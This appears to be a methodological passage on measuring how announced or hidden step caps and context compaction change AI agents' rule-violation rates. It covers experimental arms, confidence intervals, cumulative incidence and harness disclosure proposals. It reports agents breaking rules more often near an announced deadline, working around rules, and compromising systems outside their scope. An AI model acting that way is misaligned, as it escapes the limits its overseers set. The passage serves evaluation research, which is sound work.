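A researcher can measure how a step cap changes an agent's harm rate by running the same tasks in two sets of runs, called arms. In one arm, the harness imposes no cap and the agent reads nothing about limits. In the other, the harness announces a cap of *N* steps at the start and enforces it. Comparing the arms captures both the truncation effect and the anticipation effect, but no experiment described so far has run both arms and counted violations. Bouke lists a comparison of hidden and disclosed budgets first among experiments for future work.

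### Two arms counted to the same step

In the uncapped arm, the researcher records the step at which each run first breaks a rule. The share of runs with a violation by step *N* is the harm rate that a silent cap of *N* would have produced, because an agent cannot respond to a cap it has no hint of. The truncation effect is the difference between this rate and the rate over the full uncapped runs. The anticipation effect is the difference between this rate and the harm rate in the arm where the cap is announced.

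The numbers in this example are invented. Each arm has 500 runs, and the announced cap is 50 steps.

| Runs with at least one violation | Uncapped arm | Announced cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| By step 50 | 40 (8%) | 65 (13%) |
| By step 200 | 90 (18%) | No run gets this far |

Truncating runs at the cap lowers the harm rate from 18% to 8%, and the agent's anticipation of the cap raises it from 8% to 13%. The agent breaks rules more often in the steps it has, but a researcher who compared only whole runs would see the rate fall from 18% to 13% and conclude that the cap made the agent safer.

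Chance could account for some of the 5-point difference. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is the difference plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs per arm. Here the interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the data are almost as consistent with a small effect as with one that doubles the harm rate.

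Researchers should choose the number of runs beforehand. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 10% to 15% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, takes about 680 runs per arm. Smaller changes in rarer violations take more runs. Sonthalia and colleagues found a workaround rate of 1.7%, and detecting a rise from that rate to 3.7% takes about 1,030 runs per arm.

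These figures treat all runs as independent, but researchers usually run each task several times. Using the same tasks in every arm can narrow the margin of error, because differences between easy and hard tasks then cancel out. Nabi and colleagues had 544 runs per arm. Their main comparison would have had a margin of about 5.8 points either way if the runs had been independent, but they resampled whole tasks and got a margin of 3.5. The margin would narrow less if violations were scattered across tasks at random.

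The harness must also not hint at a limit in the uncapped arm or contradict the stated limit in the announced arm. In Inspect, for example, both arms should omit the standard line telling the model that it can always send more messages. Every uncapped arm needs a hidden ceiling to stop runs that would never end. A ceiling above *N* does not change the anticipation effect, but it makes the truncation effect look smaller than it is.

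Agents may also expect a limit because of their training. Repeating the announced arm with a second cap, say 100 steps, would help detect this. If violations cluster just before step 50 under one cap and step 100 under the other, the agents are responding to the announcement. If they cluster at the same step in every arm, including the uncapped one, training or the structure of the tasks is a more likely cause.

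### Why checkpoints in long runs miss anticipation

Scoring one long run at earlier checkpoints, as SpecBench does, can estimate harm rates under many silent caps with little compute. It cannot detect whether an agent changes its behaviour in anticipation of a cap, because the agent at step 50 of a long run has no reason to think that step is its last. More checkpoints would not help, since they all come from runs in which the agent had the same information. Announcing a cap of 200 and scoring at step 50 would not help either, because the agent would believe it had 150 steps left.

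### Further arms for wording, reminders and lost rules

The two-arm design measures the total effect of an announcement, including the effect of adding any sentence to the prompt. The effect of adding a sentence was large in Nabi and colleagues' program-repair test. Further arms can separate it from the effect of the limit, and can also test the effect of a context limit.

| Arm | What differs | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
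|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Instructions include a neutral sentence | Uncapped arm | Effect of any extra sentence |
| Announced cap | Instructions state the cap | Placebo | Effect of knowing the cap |
| Countdown | Each turn also shows the steps left | Announced cap with a neutral line each turn | Effect of being reminded |
| Compaction | Harness summarises older messages | Uncapped arm | Effect of the context limit |
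| Compaction with pinned rules | Harness restores the rules after each summary | Compaction | How much of that effect comes from lost rules |

Suppose that in the invented example, 50 of 500 placebo runs had a violation by step 50. The effect of knowing the cap would then be 3 percentage points instead of 5, with an interval from −1.0 to 7.0, and the researcher could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

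The placebo should resemble the announcement as closely as possible. If the announcement is "This task has a limit of 50 steps", a neutral sentence such as "This task is number 50 in the list" has the same length and contains the same number. One such sentence might still have an effect of its own, so Nabi and colleagues suggest testing several that differ in length, tone and topic. In the countdown arm, the message should give only the number of steps left, without urgent wording.

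With so many arms, some comparisons will look significant by chance. Nabi and colleagues wrote down their main comparison before collecting the data and logged every later change to the protocol with its date. To test for implicit deadlines, the main comparison should be between the announced cap and the placebo, counted up to step *N*.

The compaction arms should all use the same model to write summaries. In one test, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The three models broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, and in 33% to 93% when they worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. GLM-5.1 broke it in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gaps are large. A study that lets every model summarise its own history would attribute to the agent a weakness that lies partly in the summary.

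A test that pins the rules should also change nothing else. The inbox test in *Lost in Context Compaction* gave the agent the same summary and mailbox with and without the restated condition.

### Counting by steps at risk

The calculations so far assume that every run can be followed to step *N*. Real runs end at different points and for different reasons, and each reason needs to be handled separately.

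When the harness stops a run before any violation, the run is censored, meaning the researcher knows only that it was clean up to that point. A run that finishes its task, or stops early with an honest report, can no longer break a rule. Statisticians call these endings competing events. *Competing Risks* (2025) explains that treating competing events as censoring biases the estimate of risk. Doing so assumes that those runs would have continued and faced the same risk as the others.

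The right measure is cumulative incidence, which is the probability that a run has had a violation by a given step when it could also have ended in other ways. To calculate it, take the share of runs that are still going and still clean at each step, multiply it by the hazard at that step, and add up the results. In the notation that Bouke uses, with *e*(*t*) for the hazard of a violation and *h*(*t*) for the hazard of ending in any way:

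cumulative incidence by step *K* = sum over *t* from 1 to *K* of *e*(*t*) × (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t* − 1))

The following invented experiment has 100 runs, grouped into blocks of 20 steps to keep the arithmetic short.

| Steps | Clean runs at the start | Break a rule | Finish or stop safely | Stopped by the harness at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
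| 21–40 | 70 | 7 | 28 | 15 |
| 41–60 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

In the first block, 5 of 100 runs break a rule, which adds 5 percentage points to the cumulative incidence. In the second, 70% of runs are still going and a tenth of them break a rule, which adds 7 points. After that block, 35% of runs have neither finished nor broken a rule. The harness stops some of them, and a fifth of those that continue break a rule. Applying that hazard to the whole 35% adds another 7 points, for a cumulative incidence of 19%.

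Other methods give different answers from the same data. Dividing the 16 violations by all 100 runs gives 16%, which counts the stopped runs as safe. Treating the finished runs as censored gives 31.6%, which is far too high because it assumes that agents would have kept taking risks after finishing their work.

The 19% also depends on the assumption that the 15 runs stopped after step 40 were as risky as those that continued. Bouke therefore requires that the censoring point be fixed by the design and not depend on what happened in the run. A step cap meets this condition when the researcher counts in steps. A token budget generally doesn't, because it stops verbose runs after fewer steps, and agents that read or write a lot may also be the ones in trouble.

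Bogdanov and colleagues show how to analyse hazards with regression. Their data have one row for each step of each run, and the regression estimates how each condition changes the chance that the agent gives in at that step. A study of coding agents would also need to handle competing events, which did not arise in their waiting game because it had only one way to end early. Their regression assumes that a condition has the same effect on the log-odds at every step. An announced cap would probably matter most in the last few steps, so a study of anticipation should let the effect vary with the number of steps left. Otherwise, averaging over many ordinary steps could hide a sharp rise at the end.

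An engineer may set a cap too high by relying on hazards measured when the agent was not told of a limit. Assuming constant hazards, Bouke derives the largest cap that keeps the cumulative incidence of violations below a chosen tolerance. With a 0.2% chance of a violation and a 2% chance of finishing at each step, the cap for a 5% tolerance is 35 steps. If the harness then announces that cap and the agent takes more risks near the end, the violation rate could exceed 5%.

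### Comparing two studies over the steps they share

Suppose one laboratory caps its runs at 50 steps and reports a harm rate of 10%, and another caps the same model at 300 steps and reports 24%. If the second laboratory publishes the step of each first violation, a reader can calculate the share of its runs that had a violation by step 50. If that share is 9%, the two studies agree over the steps they have in common, and the 14-point gap comes from later steps, which the first laboratory never observed. The comparison does not show what the first laboratory's agents would have done after step 50.

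Comparing the two laboratories' rates at step 50 works only if they use similar tasks and mean the same thing by a step. Bouke found 17 different units in use across 102 safety evaluations, from single tool calls to minutes, and a risk per tool call cannot be compared with a risk per minute. The comparison also requires that neither agent knew its cap. If both did, the agents at step 50 were in different situations, one at its deadline and the other with 250 steps left. Each rate would still be correct for its own harness but would not predict the rate in the other.

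Few published evaluations allow the calculation. Of the 102 in Bouke's review, 20 released full step-by-step records and six released partial ones. Seventy-nine did not separate running out of budget from failing. A study of reasoning effort with 840 runs came closest to meeting Bouke's requirements. Its harness enforced caps of 20 and 32 turns without telling the agents, and it recorded both blocked and successful prohibited actions. However, it did not record safe stops, and because no run contained an unauthorised tool call, it could not show an effect of the cap on completed violations.

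### What the 2026 disclosure proposals ask for

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that every benchmark submission should include a "Harness Card". They measured task success, not harm, by running three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs, twice each. Switching the harness shifted a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching the model within one harness shifted it by 2.5 to 5. Changing the harness also reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons, though some of the reversed gaps were only half a point, or one run in 200.

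The card covers the timeouts for the task and for each step, the maximum number of steps, the context size, the compression policy and the stopping rule. It doesn't cover whether the agent knows these limits or how many runs reach them. This omission affects Zhang and colleagues' own experiment. All three harnesses had a cap of 50 steps, which the example card lists. They mention only in an appendix that runs in the simplest harness often found a plausible repair but then failed, in some cases because they had used up their steps. The card alone therefore doesn't show that the cap lowered that harness's score.

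Gertler, Novelli and Floridi's *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) asks for a record of the harness, including its stopping policy, compaction policy and "effective time and resource limits". It also asks for a record of each run's starting settings, any important changes during the run, and the outcome. These run records would help with limits that can change during a run, such as a command timeout that the model itself may set. The paper's example, based on Claude Code, lists a command timeout of 120 seconds that can be raised to 600.

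Gertler and colleagues also cite a case in which the harness may have mattered greatly for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside their scope could fall more than 100-fold with its production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. Gertler and colleagues caution that the figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it cannot show whether limits contributed.

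Bouke's own minimum reporting list covers most of what the other two proposals leave out.

| Information about limits | Zhang and colleagues | Gertler and colleagues | Bouke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compaction policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the agent knows its budget | No | No | Yes |
| Share of runs that reach the limit | No | No, but each run's outcome is on record | Yes |
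| Events at each step | Format of the logs only | No | Yes |

Even Bouke's list would leave gaps. A "yes" to whether the agent knows its budget could mean either a single sentence at the start or a countdown with an order to finish, so authors should print the exact words and say which model calls contained them. They should also give the share of runs stopped by each limit separately. Nabi and colleagues come close to this. They report that the enforced cap stopped 253 of 544 runs with no added sentence, 214 with the placebo and 229 with the announcement, and they count runs that reached the hidden ceiling separately.

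*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes that researchers release their run records together with the rules they used to score them. Readers could then recalculate a harm rate with stopped runs included, excluded or treated as censored. They could not detect an anticipation effect, however, unless the researchers had run the agent both with and without an announcement of the limit.

### Realism, cost and the choice of a limit

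The uncapped arm provides a comparison and is not meant to predict behaviour in deployment, so it remains useful despite the objection that every deployed agent has limits. A company that wants to know how often its product will break rules should test the product with its own limits and announcements. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish judging a deployed agent as a whole from finding out which part of it produced a result. If the company's harm rate is high, the uncapped arm can help it decide whether to change the limit, the wording or the model.

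Cost is a more serious obstacle, since the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn processes about 2.6 million tokens in 50 turns but 40 million in 200. Discounts for stored text reduce the difference in price but do not remove it. Measuring anticipation does not need these long runs, because the researcher can silently stop every uncapped run at step *N*. Measuring truncation needs only some of the runs to be long. If the researcher continues a random 100 of 500 runs to step 200 and stops the rest at 50, the total falls from about 20 billion tokens to 5 billion, though estimates for the later steps become less precise. Choosing the 100 runs at random avoids the bias that would come from continuing only the promising ones.

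The cost is modest for short tasks. Zhang and colleagues report a total of $215.79 for the final runs of their nine combinations of model and harness, with a cap of 50 steps. At that rate, five arms of 680 runs would cost roughly $400 to $800, depending on whether the total covers one or both of their runs per task. Tasks that take hours would cost far more, and agents are most likely to reach a limit on those tasks.

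No single limit suits two different models. One may need 20 steps for a task that takes another 60, so a cap of 50 would constrain only the second. SceneActBench addresses this by setting limits per task, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 by recalibrating its limits until they stopped affecting scores. The design described here doesn't need a universal cap, because readers can use a curve of cumulative incidence by step to compare models at any limit. Models that work at different speeds should also face caps scaled to their own uncapped runs, such as half the steps each one typically needs.

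Choosing such caps requires a pilot. Nabi and colleagues first planned to base theirs on the spread of token use in trial runs, but in 7 of 11 trial tasks the resulting medium cap was too small for a single model call. They switched to multiples of the tokens used in one attempt, and still had to raise the tightest cap because 24 of 164 tasks could not start under it. Agents cannot break rules on tasks they never start, so the original cap would have produced a harm rate of zero on those tasks.
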